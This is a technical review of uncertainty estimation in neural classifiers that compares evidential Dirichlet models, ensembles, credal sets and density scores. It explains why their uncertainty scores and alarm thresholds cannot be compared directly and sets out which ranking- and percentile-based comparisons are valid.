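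Without a penalty, the evidential network that averaged its loss over the second-order distribution gave intervals that were almost a single point at its mean prediction. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, mostly where there was no data. These results held at all three sample sizes, as expected with a fixed target. The target's total concentration is again 102, so where θ(x) = 0.5 its middle 95% runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, whether N is 100 or 1,000. In a simple statistical model, ten times as much data would make the interval about a third as wide.

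Jürgens and colleagues tested whether another λ would do better. They tried six values (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5) and measured the Wasserstein distance to the reference, which is how far one must move the probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance stayed fairly large inside and outside the training region, and changing λ by orders of magnitude barely changed the pattern.

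They also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples for up to 15,000 epochs, with different random starting weights. When the loss averaged over the second-order distribution, the two parameters kept growing and hadn't converged by the end. A penalty greatly slowed the growth. When the loss used only the mean, the parameters differed widely from run to run, and a penalty reduced the differences. So the penalty usefully stabilises training, but the resulting values aren't necessarily correct. A parallel experiment on regression, where the model predicts a continuous quantity, gave similar results.

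The reference can also be misleading in the extrapolation region. At x = 0.75 the true probability is 0.1, but no training input has a probability below 0.5. If all 100 retrained classifiers continued the curve upwards, the reference would be narrow there and far from the true probability. An evidential network that reported more uncertainty than the reference would then be doing better.

### Larger training sets

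Shen and colleagues trained evidential models on increasing numbers of images and computed the average mutual information on a fixed test set. Test accuracy rose with more data, but mutual information stayed almost constant and never approached zero. They saw the same on artificial data with two input features.

Small training sets give the same result as unlimited data because a network that memorises its training set fits each image's single label as if that label were certain. The best output is then 1 + 1/λ for the labelled class and 1 for the rest, so the total is again K + 1/λ. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the default in their other experiments, mutual information is about 0.0004 nats for a clear image, whether the network trained on 500 images or 50,000. A user who took this to mean that the network had almost nothing left to learn would be wrong about the one trained on 500.

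Shen and colleagues also found that expected entropy changed with λ, as the table of optima in the last section predicts.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can still stand out

A score can still rank inputs well. An AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every vacuity by a hundred would leave it unchanged. The evidential method Belief Matching trains towards the fixed target, but in experiments by Shen and colleagues it separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.975, using mutual information as the score.

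They explain this success by a link to an older detector, the free energy score that Liu and colleagues proposed for ordinary softmax classifiers. The score is −ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), which is low for familiar inputs. If α_k = exp(z_k), it equals −ln α_0, so ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by vacuity. A training version of the energy detector pushes the energy of ordinary inputs below one threshold and that of outliers above another. A Prior Network does nearly the same thing, with thresholds of −ln(1/λ) and −ln K. For ten classes and λ = 0.01, these are −4.6 and −2.3.

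Two experiments support this reading. In the first, Shen and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and four OOD datasets. Smaller values always gave a better average AUROC. So the λ that gives the best OOD detection also sets the score for ordinary images almost to zero, however much the model has learned about them. In the second, they replaced the evidential loss with the squared difference between ln α and the logarithm of the target parameters, which involves no averaging over a Dirichlet. OOD detection worked about as well as it had with the evidential loss.

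This still doesn't explain why α_0 should be lower on inputs outside the training region. Belief Matching did well on images, but on two-dimensional artificial data it did not usefully distinguish the training region from the space around it. The useful signal on images therefore probably comes from the features the network learns, not from the loss. Jürgens and colleagues suggest that the scores may act as estimates of how densely the training data fill the feature space, but say this needs more research.

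Training with outliers doesn't guarantee good results either. Shen and colleagues found that the results of Prior Networks depended strongly on whether the network used batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch. Removing it improved OOD detection. This dependence may explain why papers report such different results for the same method.

### Learning the spread from retrained networks

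Shen and colleagues conclude from the theoretical criticism that the spread must come from outside the loss. Their method, bootstrap distillation, approximates the reference distribution using only the one dataset a practitioner has. They trained an ordinary classifier on each of 100 random subsets, each containing 80% of the training images. They then trained a single Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of the 100 predictions for each image, so testing still takes only one forward pass.

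This corrects the trend. Average epistemic uncertainty fell steadily toward zero as the training set grew, while it stayed flat for the other evidential methods. But the size of the score depends on the fraction of the data in each subset, because two subsets that each hold 80% of the data overlap heavily. For a simple average, the variance between such subsets is only a quarter of the variance between fresh datasets, while subsets with half of the data would give the right value. The ratio won't be exactly a quarter for neural networks, because they also vary with their random starting weights.

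Bootstrap distillation improved ranking only slightly on CIFAR-10, the easier benchmark. Its four AUROCs averaged 0.949, compared with 0.943 for Belief Matching, both using mutual information. The advantage was clearer on CIFAR-100, where Shen and colleagues also got better results by increasing the number of subsets from 5 to 100. Each subset requires a full training run, so the method loses the fast training that made evidential learning attractive, although prediction still takes little compute.

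### A more flexible distribution

Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, keep the single training run but change the distribution. Their network outputs the usual Dirichlet parameters, a set of weights and an amount τ. These define a weighted mixture of K Dirichlets, in which component k adds τ to the parameter for class k. For a handwritten digit that could be a 7 or a 9, the mixture can put one peak near each answer, whereas a single Dirichlet with parameters above 1 has only one peak.

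They repeated the data-size test on subsets of CIFAR-10 from 500 to 50,000 images. Average epistemic uncertainty fell with each increase in subset size for their method, while the standard method and a recent variant showed no consistent trend. Their method also ranked the data better, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 91.2, against 79.1 for the standard method, when CIFAR-10 was the ordinary data and house numbers were the OOD data.

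A falling curve is weaker evidence than it looks. This epistemic score is the sum of the variances of the class probabilities, and variance also falls when predictions become more confident. If the highest of ten class probabilities rises from 0.60 to 0.95 and the concentration stays fixed, the main term of the score drops by a factor of six. Accuracy rises with more data, so some of the decline may come from more confident predictions.

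The theoretical problem also remains, because the loss still contains the variance term, which favours a single point at any sample size. In practice, spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can amplify its input, holds the concentrations down. Yoon and Kim acknowledge that the method still relies on external regularisation to control epistemic uncertainty. They didn't compare the size of that uncertainty with a reference distribution, so they have shown only a better ranking and a trend in the right direction.

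### Renaming the score

*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, from May 2026, accepts that the score doesn't vanish with unlimited data. It argues that vacuity measures what Malinin and Gales call distributional uncertainty, which leaves out uncertainty about the network's weights.

The paper shows that vacuity closely follows mutual information and the sum of variances across test images. This is expected, because all three are approximately proportional to 1/α_0 when α_0 is large. A more informative experiment used images with increasing amounts of snow, noise and other corruption. The three scores rose together, while the epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble followed a different trend. This supports the claim that vacuity and ensemble disagreement are different quantities, but it doesn't show that the size of vacuity is right for either one.

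The paper also uses a prior weight that shrinks with evidence, similar to the one Jøsang and colleagues proposed, and adjusts the penalty weight according to the total concentration accumulated during training. Neither change measures how many training examples resemble a given input, so the score's absolute value still isn't tied to an amount of data. The effect on ranking was mixed. With house numbers as the OOD data, vacuity scored 92.6 on the precision–recall measure, against 85.0 for the best earlier variant in the comparison. With CIFAR-100 it scored 85.4 against 87.7. The new method's standard deviations were 6.0 and 5.1, so neither difference is reliable.

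### A useful heuristic

Other papers keep the method but claim less for it. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, 2026) uses evidential learning to estimate how relevant a search result is from users' clicks. In this model, the probability of a click is the probability that the user looks at the result's position on the page, multiplied by the probability that the result appeals to them. The model predicts a Beta distribution, the two-class Dirichlet, for each of these two probabilities.

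They show that their own objective has the same flaw, because distributions that shrink to a single point can always reach its maximum. They still use it, citing Meinert and colleagues' argument that practitioners should treat evidential learning as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues made this argument after criticising evidential regression on similar grounds, so they were aware of the problem.

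The defence is fair if the score is used only to rank items. A search engine could use such a score to choose which new items to show to a few more users, and would only need the uncertain items to rank above the others. But reading the middle 95% of a predicted Beta distribution as a range that contains the true relevance 95% of the time requires the absolute width to be right, and a good ranking is no evidence of that.

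## Why can scores from different families not be compared directly?

Ranking inputs by uncertainty uses only one model's scores, but choosing between an evidential classifier and an ensemble, or moving an alarm threshold from one to the other, requires both models' scores to mean the same thing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that researchers often regard methods that output a distribution and methods that output a credal set as fundamentally non-comparable. They compared the two by building both from the same network predictions, but left out Dirichlet models because they saw no principled way to build one from another method's predictions. Distillation, covered in the last section, fits a Dirichlet to the predictions of other networks, but it requires training a new network.

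### What each method reports

In the appendix to their benchmark, Hofman and colleagues define the epistemic score they use for each method. Here are six of them, with K classes:

| Method | Epistemic score | Unit | Range | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Mutual information across 10 networks | nats | 0 to ln min(10, K) | Random starting weights and batch order |
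| Monte Carlo dropout | Mutual information across 100 runs of one network | nats | 0 to ln min(100, K) | Random masks that remove half the activations |
| Evidential deep learning | Vacuity, K/α_0 | none | 0 to 1 | Total evidence from one network |
| Posterior Network | Vacuity, K/α_0 | none | 0 to 1 | Density of each class's training examples, times their number |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) | Negative log density of the features | nats, plus a constant set by the scale of the features | no fixed limits | How rare similar features are in the training data |
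| Credal wrapper | Upper minus lower entropy | nats | 0 to ln K | The most extreme predictions of 10 networks |

DDU trains one softmax network, fits a Gaussian distribution to the feature vectors of each class, and scores a new input by how improbable its features are under the mixture of these Gaussians. The credal wrapper limits each class's probability to the range between the lowest and highest values that any network gave it, and its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those limits. Hofman and colleagues reuse the ensemble's ten networks for the credal wrapper, so the ensemble and credal wrapper rows differ only in the formula.

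The scores labelled aleatoric also vary by method. The benchmark uses expected entropy for ensembles, softmax entropy for DDU, and one minus the highest predicted probability for Posterior Networks.

### Different formulas

A vacuity of 0.3 and a mutual information of 0.3 nats correspond to very different states, even for the same kind of model. A ten-class Dirichlet with a vacuity of 0.3 has a total concentration of 33.3 and a mutual information between 0.11 and 0.13 nats. A mutual information of 0.3 nats occurs in a Dirichlet such as (1.3, …, 1.3), whose vacuity is 0.77. An ensemble of ten has a similar mutual information (0.325 nats) when nine members are certain of one class and the tenth is certain of another.

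The choice of formula affects the score even when the predictions are identical. Wang and colleagues use three measures for a set of predictions and three for the credal set built from it, and Hofman and colleagues also test a zero-one measure. The table shows all seven for ten networks that distinguish cats from dogs. In case A, nine networks are certain of cat and one is certain of dog. In case B, five are certain of cat and five are certain of dog. In case C, five networks give cat a probability of 0.9 and the other five 0.7.

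| Measure | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.032 |
| Sum of the class variances | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Wasserstein distance to the nearest single prediction | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Zero-one disagreement | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Upper minus lower entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.286 |
| Generalised Hartley measure (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
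| Maximum mean imprecision | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The first four measures use all ten predictions, whereas the last three depend only on the extremes. One network that confidently disagrees with the rest therefore widens the credal set as much as five do. In case C, the entropy gap of the credal set is nine times the mutual information. The zero-one measure takes the difference between the probabilities each network gives to its own top class and to the ensemble's top class, then averages this difference over the networks. It is therefore zero whenever all the networks have the same top class, however much their probabilities differ.

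Wang and colleagues use base-2 logarithms, so their entropy-based values are 1.44 times those in the table. Their Wasserstein formula also sums the distances without dividing by the number of networks, although a uniform distribution over the predictions requires that division. As written, the formula gives 1 for case A instead of 0.10, and 2 for an ensemble of twenty networks with the same proportions.

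The choice of uncertainty measure can change how well a method appears to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Hofman and colleagues trained dropout networks on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data. On the same predictions, mutual information gave an AUROC of 0.898 and the zero-one measure gave 0.633. They conclude that a benchmark should state the measure as explicitly as the method.

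Evidential methods also differ in the uncertainty measure they report. Jürgens and colleagues list sixteen methods, six of which report pseudo-counts, five a variance, four mutual information and one the entropy of the second-order distribution. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) identifies this variety across the whole field as an obstacle to systematic comparison. The thesis applies two measures of credal set size to the same models on CIFAR-10, and their scales differ.

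Density scores are the least comparable with the others because, like a Posterior Network's evidence, they depend on the units of the features. Suppose a network has 512 independent, normally distributed features with standard deviation 1. The average negative log density of a familiar input is then about 726 nats. If the features were ten times smaller but carried the same information, it would be about −452 nats. Rescaling shifts every input's score by the same amount, so it changes the values but not the ranking within one model.

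The choice of layer also affects the score. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, estimated densities at different depths of the same networks. Scores from shallow layers were more likely to mark new data as OOD, while scores from deeper layers behaved more like ensemble scores. For large layers they first reduced the number of dimensions, which changes the scale again. They also argue that epistemic uncertainty should be high only for unfamiliar inputs on which the model does worse. However, a density score is high for any unusual feature vector, including one the network classifies correctly.

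### The same formula with different limits

Reporting mutual information for every model would give the scores the same formula but would not put them on the same scale, because the standard evidential set-up can produce only a small part of the range of values that an ensemble can.

Grouping the terms that contain α_k and those that contain α_0, as in the earlier comparison with vacuity, turns the closed form for a Dirichlet with means m_k = α_k/α_0 into

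mutual information = Σ_k m_k · g(α_k) − g(α_0), where g(x) = ψ(x + 1) − ln x

The rest of the argument needs two properties of g, and both follow from a standard integral for the digamma function:

g(x) = ∫ e^(−xt) · [1/t − 1/(e^t − 1)] dt, for t from 0 to infinity

The bracket is positive because e^t − 1 is larger than t, so g is positive. The factor e^(−xt) shrinks as x grows, so g is decreasing.

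If every α_k is at least 1, each g(α_k) is therefore at most g(1). The weighted average of these values can't exceed g(1) either, and subtracting the positive number g(α_0) makes the result smaller still:

mutual information < g(1) = ψ(2) = 1 − 0.577 = 0.423 nats

Here 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The bound holds for any number of classes K and any amount of evidence. For a given K, the flat Dirichlet has the highest value, which is 0.193 for two classes, 0.374 for ten and 0.422 for a thousand.

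An ensemble has a much higher limit. Its mutual information is how much we learn about the label when told which member made the prediction. This can't exceed the information in the member's identity, which is ln M for M members, or in the label, which is at most ln K. The limit is therefore ln min(M, K), and an ensemble reaches it when its members are certain of different classes and spread evenly over as many classes as possible. For ten members and ten classes, the limit is 2.30 nats, over six times the value for the flat Dirichlet.

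Suppose a system built around such an ensemble sends an image to a person whenever mutual information exceeds 0.5 nats. If each member puts all its probability on one class, an eight-to-two split gives 0.5004 nats, just over the threshold, while a nine-to-one split gives only 0.325. If someone replaces the ensemble with an evidential classifier and keeps the threshold, the system will never send an image, because even the teapot, with no evidence for any class, scores only 0.374.

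A threshold of 0.5 bits (0.347 nats) would flag an input to the evidential classifier only when the total evidence across all ten classes was below about one. A user could easily misread either result as a sign that the model is very confident.

The bound depends on every concentration parameter being at least 1, as in the standard set-up. Prior Networks with α_k = exp(z_k) have no such minimum, and their limit is ln K, as for a large ensemble. Tuning the prior weight also changes the limit. If the smallest possible parameter is w, the bound becomes g(w) by the same argument. For ten classes, the output for zero evidence has a mutual information of 0.447 nats at w = 0.8 and 1.456 nats at w = 0.1, and both values of w are tuned settings of a single method, Re-EDL. The threshold of 0.5 would flag no inputs at w = 0.8, but it would flag the teapot at w = 0.1.

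An ensemble rarely reaches its limit, because its members seldom give completely certain and contradictory answers. In practice, its score may exceed an evidential classifier's by less than a factor of six, or fall below it if the members all make the same mistake. Multiplying by a constant therefore cannot convert one score into the other.

### The same formula after different training

Two models can use the same formula, with the same possible range, and still give very different scores to an input that both have learned perfectly. Expected entropy, the aleatoric score, illustrates this well because its correct value is sometimes known. For example, it should be 0 for an image that is certainly a cat, because the label has no randomness.

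An ensemble comes close to this. If every member gives the right class a probability of 0.999 and divides the rest equally among nine other classes, expected entropy is 0.01 nats. An evidential classifier does not, because its training aims at the fixed target α_k = 1 + η_k/λ that Shen and colleagues derived. For a cat image and ten classes, this gives:

| Model | Concentration parameters | Expected entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
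|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, λ = 0.1 | (11, 1, …, 1) | 1.49 | 0.190 |
| Evidential, λ = 0.01 | (101, 1, …, 1) | 0.43 | 0.035 |
| Ensemble that has learned the label | none | about 0 | about 0 |

Most of the 0.43 comes from the nine wrong classes, which contribute 0.35 because their parameters can't fall below 1. The model has nothing left to learn about the image, yet its aleatoric score is still higher than the 0.325 nats that a well-trained ensemble would give to an image labelled cat nine times out of ten and dog once. With λ = 0.1, the score exceeds 1.39, the entropy of a fair choice among four classes. The difference from the ensemble's score comes entirely from λ, but someone comparing the two directly would mistake it for noise in the data.

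The original loss of Sensoy and colleagues has no such fixed target for clear images, but the mismatch remains. The average evidence found in such networks is 283 for the correct class and 1.7 for all the others combined. A ten-class Dirichlet with that evidence has an expected entropy of about 0.22 nats.

Total uncertainty also cannot be compared directly across methods, even though it ranges from 0 to ln K for all of them. For the cat image, it is 0.46 nats for the evidential model with λ = 0.01 and 0.01 nats for the ensemble.

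Sampling methods also give different scores from each other. Wimmer and colleagues trained a classifier to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested it on random polygons, which belong to neither class. They compared a deep ensemble with a Laplace approximation, which trains one network, puts a Gaussian distribution around its weights and samples from it. Both used ten predictions and the same entropy formulas. Both gave higher uncertainty on the polygons, as expected, but the total from the Laplace approximation was about five times as high as the ensemble's. Almost all of the increase in the Laplace approximation was epistemic, while in the ensemble both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose.

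They then made the rectangles more and more square, which should mainly raise aleatoric uncertainty because a near-square is hard to assign to either class. The ensemble behaved roughly as expected, but the Laplace approximation attributed most of the uncertainty to the epistemic part and left the aleatoric part almost unchanged. Both methods used the same formulas, so the difference must come from how each produces its ten predictions.

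Even ensemble methods differ in what makes their members vary. When Hofman and colleagues start from an already trained network, as they do for ImageNet, all ten members begin with the same weights and differ only through the randomness of further training. The SubEnsemble variant shares everything except the last layer, so its members can differ less. The DARE variant pushes the weights to be as large as possible while the network still fits the training data, which makes the members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. All of these methods compute mutual information across ten members, but for the same input DARE might give a score of 0.3 nats and SubEnsemble a score near zero.

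Credal scores also depend on the method's settings. Credal ensembling can discard a chosen fraction of its members, starting with the most outlying, before it builds the set. In case A, where one network of ten disagrees, discarding a tenth of the members lowers the score from 0.693 to 0. Hofman and colleagues discard none, because earlier work found that this worked best. Adding members never shrinks a credal set, so a credal score from a hundred networks can't be lower than one from ten of those networks, whereas mutual information can rise or fall as members are added.

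### Models with different numbers of classes

Vacuity goes wrong when software assumes the wrong number of answer options for some inputs. Comparing two models that each use the right number is also a problem, because every score depends on K in its own way. This table shows the highest value that each score can take:

| Score | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
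| Mutual information, Dirichlet with all α_k ≥ 1 | 0.193 | 0.374 | 0.422 |
| Mutual information, ensemble of 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Mutual information, 100 dropout runs | 0.693 | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| Upper minus lower entropy of a credal set | 0.693 | 2.303 | 6.908 |

The ensemble score cannot exceed ln 10 because the ensemble has only ten members, so the ratio between its maximum and that of a credal set built from the same networks changes with the number of classes, K, in the dataset. The credal score can reach ln K with only two members. For example, if one member gives ten classes equal probabilities and the other is certain of the first class, the credal set's probability limits allow every vector from complete certainty to the uniform one. The credal score is then 2.303 nats, while the mutual information is 0.526 nats.

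Vacuity cannot be compared directly across datasets with different numbers of classes K, even though its maximum is always 1, because the same amount of evidence gives a different vacuity for each K. A total evidence of 90 gives a vacuity of 0.10 with ten classes and 0.92 with a thousand. At the optimum above, vacuity is K/(K + 1/λ), so for λ = 0.01 a perfectly familiar input has a vacuity of 0.02 with two classes, 0.09 with ten, 0.50 with a hundred and 0.91 with a thousand. Keeping it at 0.09 with a thousand classes would require λ = 0.0001. The increase comes from the prior, which contains more imaginary observations when there are more classes, and does not mean that the inputs are less familiar.

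A density score depends directly on K only because its mixture has one Gaussian per class. If the classes are equally common and well separated, each Gaussian's density is multiplied by 1/K, which adds ln K to the score. That is 2.3 nats for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The length of the feature vector matters far more. Hofman and colleagues use a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, which usually have 512 and 2,048 features. With independent features of standard deviation 1, the average score of a familiar input would be 726 nats for the first and 2,906 for the second.

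Some measures are impractical when the number of classes, K, is large. The generalised Hartley measure sums a term for every subset of the classes, and there are 1,024 subsets for ten classes and 2^1000 for a thousand. Studies that cover both datasets with few classes and datasets with many may therefore have to use a different measure for each, and the resulting scores can't be compared numerically.

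### What happens to a copied threshold

A threshold applies to the absolute size of a score, so all of these differences affect it. The examples below follow from the numbers above, with the evidential classifiers at the optimum. "Familiar" means an input whose label the model has learned perfectly.

| Rule | Where someone set it | Where someone copied it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information above 0.5 nats | Ensemble of 10, ten classes | Evidential, ten classes | Never fires |
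| Mutual information above 0.3 nats | Evidential, ten classes | Ensemble of 10 | Fires when one certain member contradicts nine others |
| Vacuity above 0.3 | Evidential, λ = 0.01, ten classes | Evidential, λ = 0.1, ten classes | Fires on every familiar input (0.50) |
| Vacuity above 0.3 | Evidential, λ = 0.01, ten classes | Evidential, λ = 0.01, a thousand classes | Fires on every familiar input (0.91) |
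| Negative log density above 800 nats | DDU, 512 features with standard deviation 1 | DDU, the same features ten times smaller | Fires only on inputs that score 1,250 nats above the average |

In three of these five cases, the method's name and the score's formula stay the same. A team that retrains its model with a new penalty weight can therefore invalidate its threshold without changing the code that applies it.

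A rule that never fires is harder to notice than one that fires on every input. If every case went to review, people would notice on the first day, but when a rule never fires, nobody complains and the classifier's accuracy is unchanged. This error can be found by feeding the system inputs that ought to trigger the rule, or by calculating the highest score the model can produce, as above.

Dividing each score by its maximum gives every score except the density the same range, from 0 to 1, but it doesn't remove the differences caused by training. For example, a ten-class evidential classifier would give a familiar image 0.51 of the maximum mutual information at λ = 0.1 and 0.09 at λ = 0.01, while a well-trained ensemble would give it close to 0. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore label the same image unfamiliar for the first model and familiar for the other two.

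## Which comparisons across methods are valid?

A comparison between methods is valid when it doesn't depend on the absolute size of their scores, or when data from outside the models show what that size should be. Most benchmarks use only how each score ranks the inputs, so the size of the scores doesn't affect the result.

### Comparing rankings

Methods can be compared by ranking the test inputs with each method's own score and measuring how well each ranking performs on a task. For OOD detection, the usual metric is AUROC, the fraction of pairs of one OOD and one in-distribution input in which the OOD input has the higher score, with ties counted as half.

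Applying a strictly increasing function to a score, such as a logarithm or a change of units, does not change its AUROC, because the function preserves the order of the scores. For example, vacuity K/α_0 rises whenever −α_0 rises, so the two always have the same AUROC if K is the same for every input. Mutual information can rank inputs differently from vacuity, so its AUROC can differ.

Here is a made-up example with ten classes and four images:

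| Image | Evidential output | −α_0 | Vacuity | Mutual information | Ensemble's mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | (91, 1, …, 1) | −100 | 0.100 | 0.038 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary 2 | (37, 1, …, 1) | −46 | 0.217 | 0.083 | 0.30 |
| OOD 1 | (5, …, 5) | −50 | 0.200 | 0.087 | 0.90 |
| OOD 2 | (2, …, 2) | −20 | 0.500 | 0.205 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Vacuity scores OOD 1 lower than Ordinary 2, so it ranks three of the four pairs correctly. Mutual information, computed from the same network, ranks all four correctly. The ensemble has the same AUROC as vacuity but misranks a different pair, OOD 2 and Ordinary 2. Two methods with equal AUROCs can therefore flag different inputs, and AUROC doesn't show whether 0.30 nats is a sensible score for an ordinary image.

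The area under the precision–recall curve also depends only on the order of the scores, but it changes with the proportion of OOD inputs in the test data. The standard test sets hold 26,032 photographs of house numbers and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the house numbers are the OOD inputs and count as the positive class, a random score gets an area of 0.72 on the full sets, while its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the proportion. Hofman and colleagues cut the house-number set to 10,000 images, which would lower the area to 0.50.

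Selective prediction needs more care, because the usual result also depends on how accurate the classifier is. The classifier declines the inputs with the highest uncertainty, and the accuracy–rejection curve plots its accuracy on the rest as the share of declined inputs r grows from 0 towards 1. If the accuracy is a and the scores are random, the curve is flat and the area under it is a. If the classifier declines all its errors first, its accuracy is a/(1 − r) until no errors remain, and 1 after that. The area is then

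a − a ln a

A classifier with 95% accuracy and random uncertainty scores has an area under the accuracy-rejection curve of 0.950, and so does a classifier with 70% accuracy whose scores perfectly separate correct predictions from errors. Subtracting the accuracy a from the area and dividing by the largest possible gain, −a ln a, gives 0 for the first classifier and 1 for the second.

In active learning, an uncertainty score should be credited only with its gain over random selection with the same model, because a better classifier can reach higher accuracy without a better score. On CIFAR-10, Hofman and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled images and let each method choose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds, retraining after every round. They measured mean accuracy over all rounds, which is high for any method that learns well from whatever images it gets, so they also ran the same models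 with randomly chosen images. The ensembles did best overall, but even with random images they matched a single network that chose its images by margin sampling, which looks for a small gap between the two highest class probabilities.

### Applying one formula to every distribution

Methods that output a second-order distribution can be compared with the same formula, and mutual information is a natural choice because it has a closed form for Dirichlets and a sample version for ensembles. Differences in AUROC then come from the distributions. The raw values still have different ranges and depend on training, for the reasons in the previous section, so they measure how widely each distribution spreads, not how much each model has left to learn. Drawing ten vectors from the Dirichlet and applying the sample version to both models ensures that small-sample bias affects both scores.

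Conversely, one can turn an ensemble into a Dirichlet. Woo (2022), in *Analytic Mutual Information in Bayesian Neural Networks*, assumes that a dropout network's predictions for one input follow a Dirichlet and derives closed forms for expected entropy and mutual information. Woo's expression for mutual information has many more terms than the one derived earlier, but repeatedly applying ψ(x + 1) = ψ(x) + 1/x reduces it to the same formula.

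The simplest way to fit the Dirichlet is to match the variance. If the predictions for a class have mean m and variance v, the variance formula gives

α_0 = m(1 − m)/v − 1

In case C of the previous section, five networks give cat a probability of 0.9 and five give it 0.7. The mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.01, so α_0 = 15 and the fitted Dirichlet is (12, 3). Its mutual information is 0.031 nats, close to the 0.032 nats computed directly from the ten predictions.

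The fit is less useful when the networks contradict each other. If nine networks give cat 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.01, the fitted parameters are about (0.102, 0.012). The fit still gives a reasonable mutual information, 0.310 nats compared with 0.286 computed directly from the networks' predictions. But both parameters are below 1, which the standard evidential set-up doesn't allow, and K/α_0 is 17.5, which can't be a share of belief because it exceeds 1. The parameters and K/α_0 can therefore have very different ranges for an ensemble and an evidential classifier, even when both are in Dirichlet form.

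With three or more classes, a single Dirichlet may be unable to match both an ensemble's mean and its variance for every class. In the earlier ensemble, suppose half the networks predict truck with certainty and the other half each give cat and lynx probability 0.5. Matching the variance for truck gives α_0 = 0, while matching it for cat or lynx gives α_0 = 2. The fitted mutual information is 1.04 nats as α_0 approaches 0 and 0.35 nats at α_0 = 2, compared with 0.69 nats for the ensemble itself.

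Woo uses maximum likelihood instead of the variance. The best-fitting parameters satisfy

ψ(α_k) − ψ(α_0) = average of ln p_k over the predictions

for every class, because the left-hand side is the Dirichlet's own average of ln p_k. Woo's paper prints the logarithm of the average on the right instead. That version has no solution. For every Dirichlet the average of ln p_k is below the logarithm of the mean of p_k, so a solution would need a mean larger than the observed one in every class, while both means add up to 1. The printed iteration therefore never settles. With ten classes, each step adds about 4.5 to α_0. This probably explains Woo's remark that the starting values strongly affect the result. Code for this method should average the logarithms, and it needs a rule for predictions of exactly zero, whose logarithm is infinite. For classes with almost no probability, Woo sets α_k to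 0.

Woo tested the fitted scores in active learning on handwritten digits and letters, where they gave higher accuracy than the usual sample estimate over three runs. Active learning uses only the ranking of the scores, so the result doesn't show that the fitted values are accurate.

### Setting thresholds at the same percentile

A system that raises alarms needs a threshold, and the previous section showed that a threshold doesn't transfer between models. The same rule can still be used to set each model's threshold. Each model is run on the same ordinary validation images, and its threshold is set at the 95th percentile of its own scores. Every model then flags about 5% of ordinary inputs, so it is fair to compare the shares of OOD inputs that they flag. The threshold might be a vacuity of 0.14 for one model and a mutual information of 0.06 nats for another. Applying an increasing transformation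 to the scores doesn't change which inputs are flagged, because the percentile moves with the scores. After retraining with a new regularisation weight λ, one only has to compute the percentile again.

This comparison can disagree with AUROC. Suppose method X ranks 60% of the OOD inputs above all ordinary ones and scatters the rest at random among them. Its AUROC is 0.80, and it flags 62% of the OOD inputs at the 5% threshold. Method Y ranks every OOD input above 85% of the ordinary ones and below the other 15%. Its AUROC is higher, at 0.85, but it flags none of the OOD inputs at that threshold. A team that can review only 5% of its traffic would do better with X.

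The validation images must not come from the training set, since a network usually gives its training images lower uncertainty. There must also be enough of them, because the share of ordinary inputs that a threshold flags varies with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points when the threshold is set on 100 images, 0.7 points with 1,000 and 0.2 with 10,000. If many scores are tied, it may be impossible to flag exactly the chosen share of images. Hofman and colleagues found that the zero-one measure is exactly zero for most inputs. If it is zero for more than 95% of the validation images, no threshold flags exactly 5% of them.

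Two models with the same false-alarm rate aren't necessarily equally ignorant about the inputs they flag. An input at the 95th percentile of a model's uncertainty scores is unusual for that model, but the percentile doesn't measure how ignorant the model is about it. The false-alarm rate also holds only while ordinary inputs resemble the validation images. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces noisier images, each model's rate will change by a different amount.

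### Checking against many human labels

Checking whether the size of a score is right requires a reference value. Some datasets provide one by collecting labels from many people for the same item. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the proportions of the votes estimate the true class probabilities.

Expected entropy should match the entropy of people's votes on an image. If 34 of 51 people choose cat and 17 choose dog, the entropy of the votes is 0.64 nats. If those proportions are the true probabilities, an evidential classifier at the optimum for λ = 0.01 gives the image an expected entropy of 0.97 nats. Most of the excess comes from the eight classes that nobody chose, which have no evidence. Entropy computed from a sample of votes is slightly too low on average, but for 51 votes split between two classes the error is only about 0.01 nats.

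The votes can also test the spread. Hofman and colleagues checked how often a credal set contains the vote proportions. On two-class magnetic resonance images, one method's sets contained them for 83% of the images, with probability intervals 0.67 wide on average, while another's contained them for 27%, with intervals 0.13 wide. On microscopy pictures of mouse bone, all three methods' sets contained them for fewer than 5% of the images. They didn't run this test on evidential classifiers, but it would be easy to check whether the region that holds 95% of a Dirichlet's probability contains the vote proportions for roughly 95% of the images, as it should.

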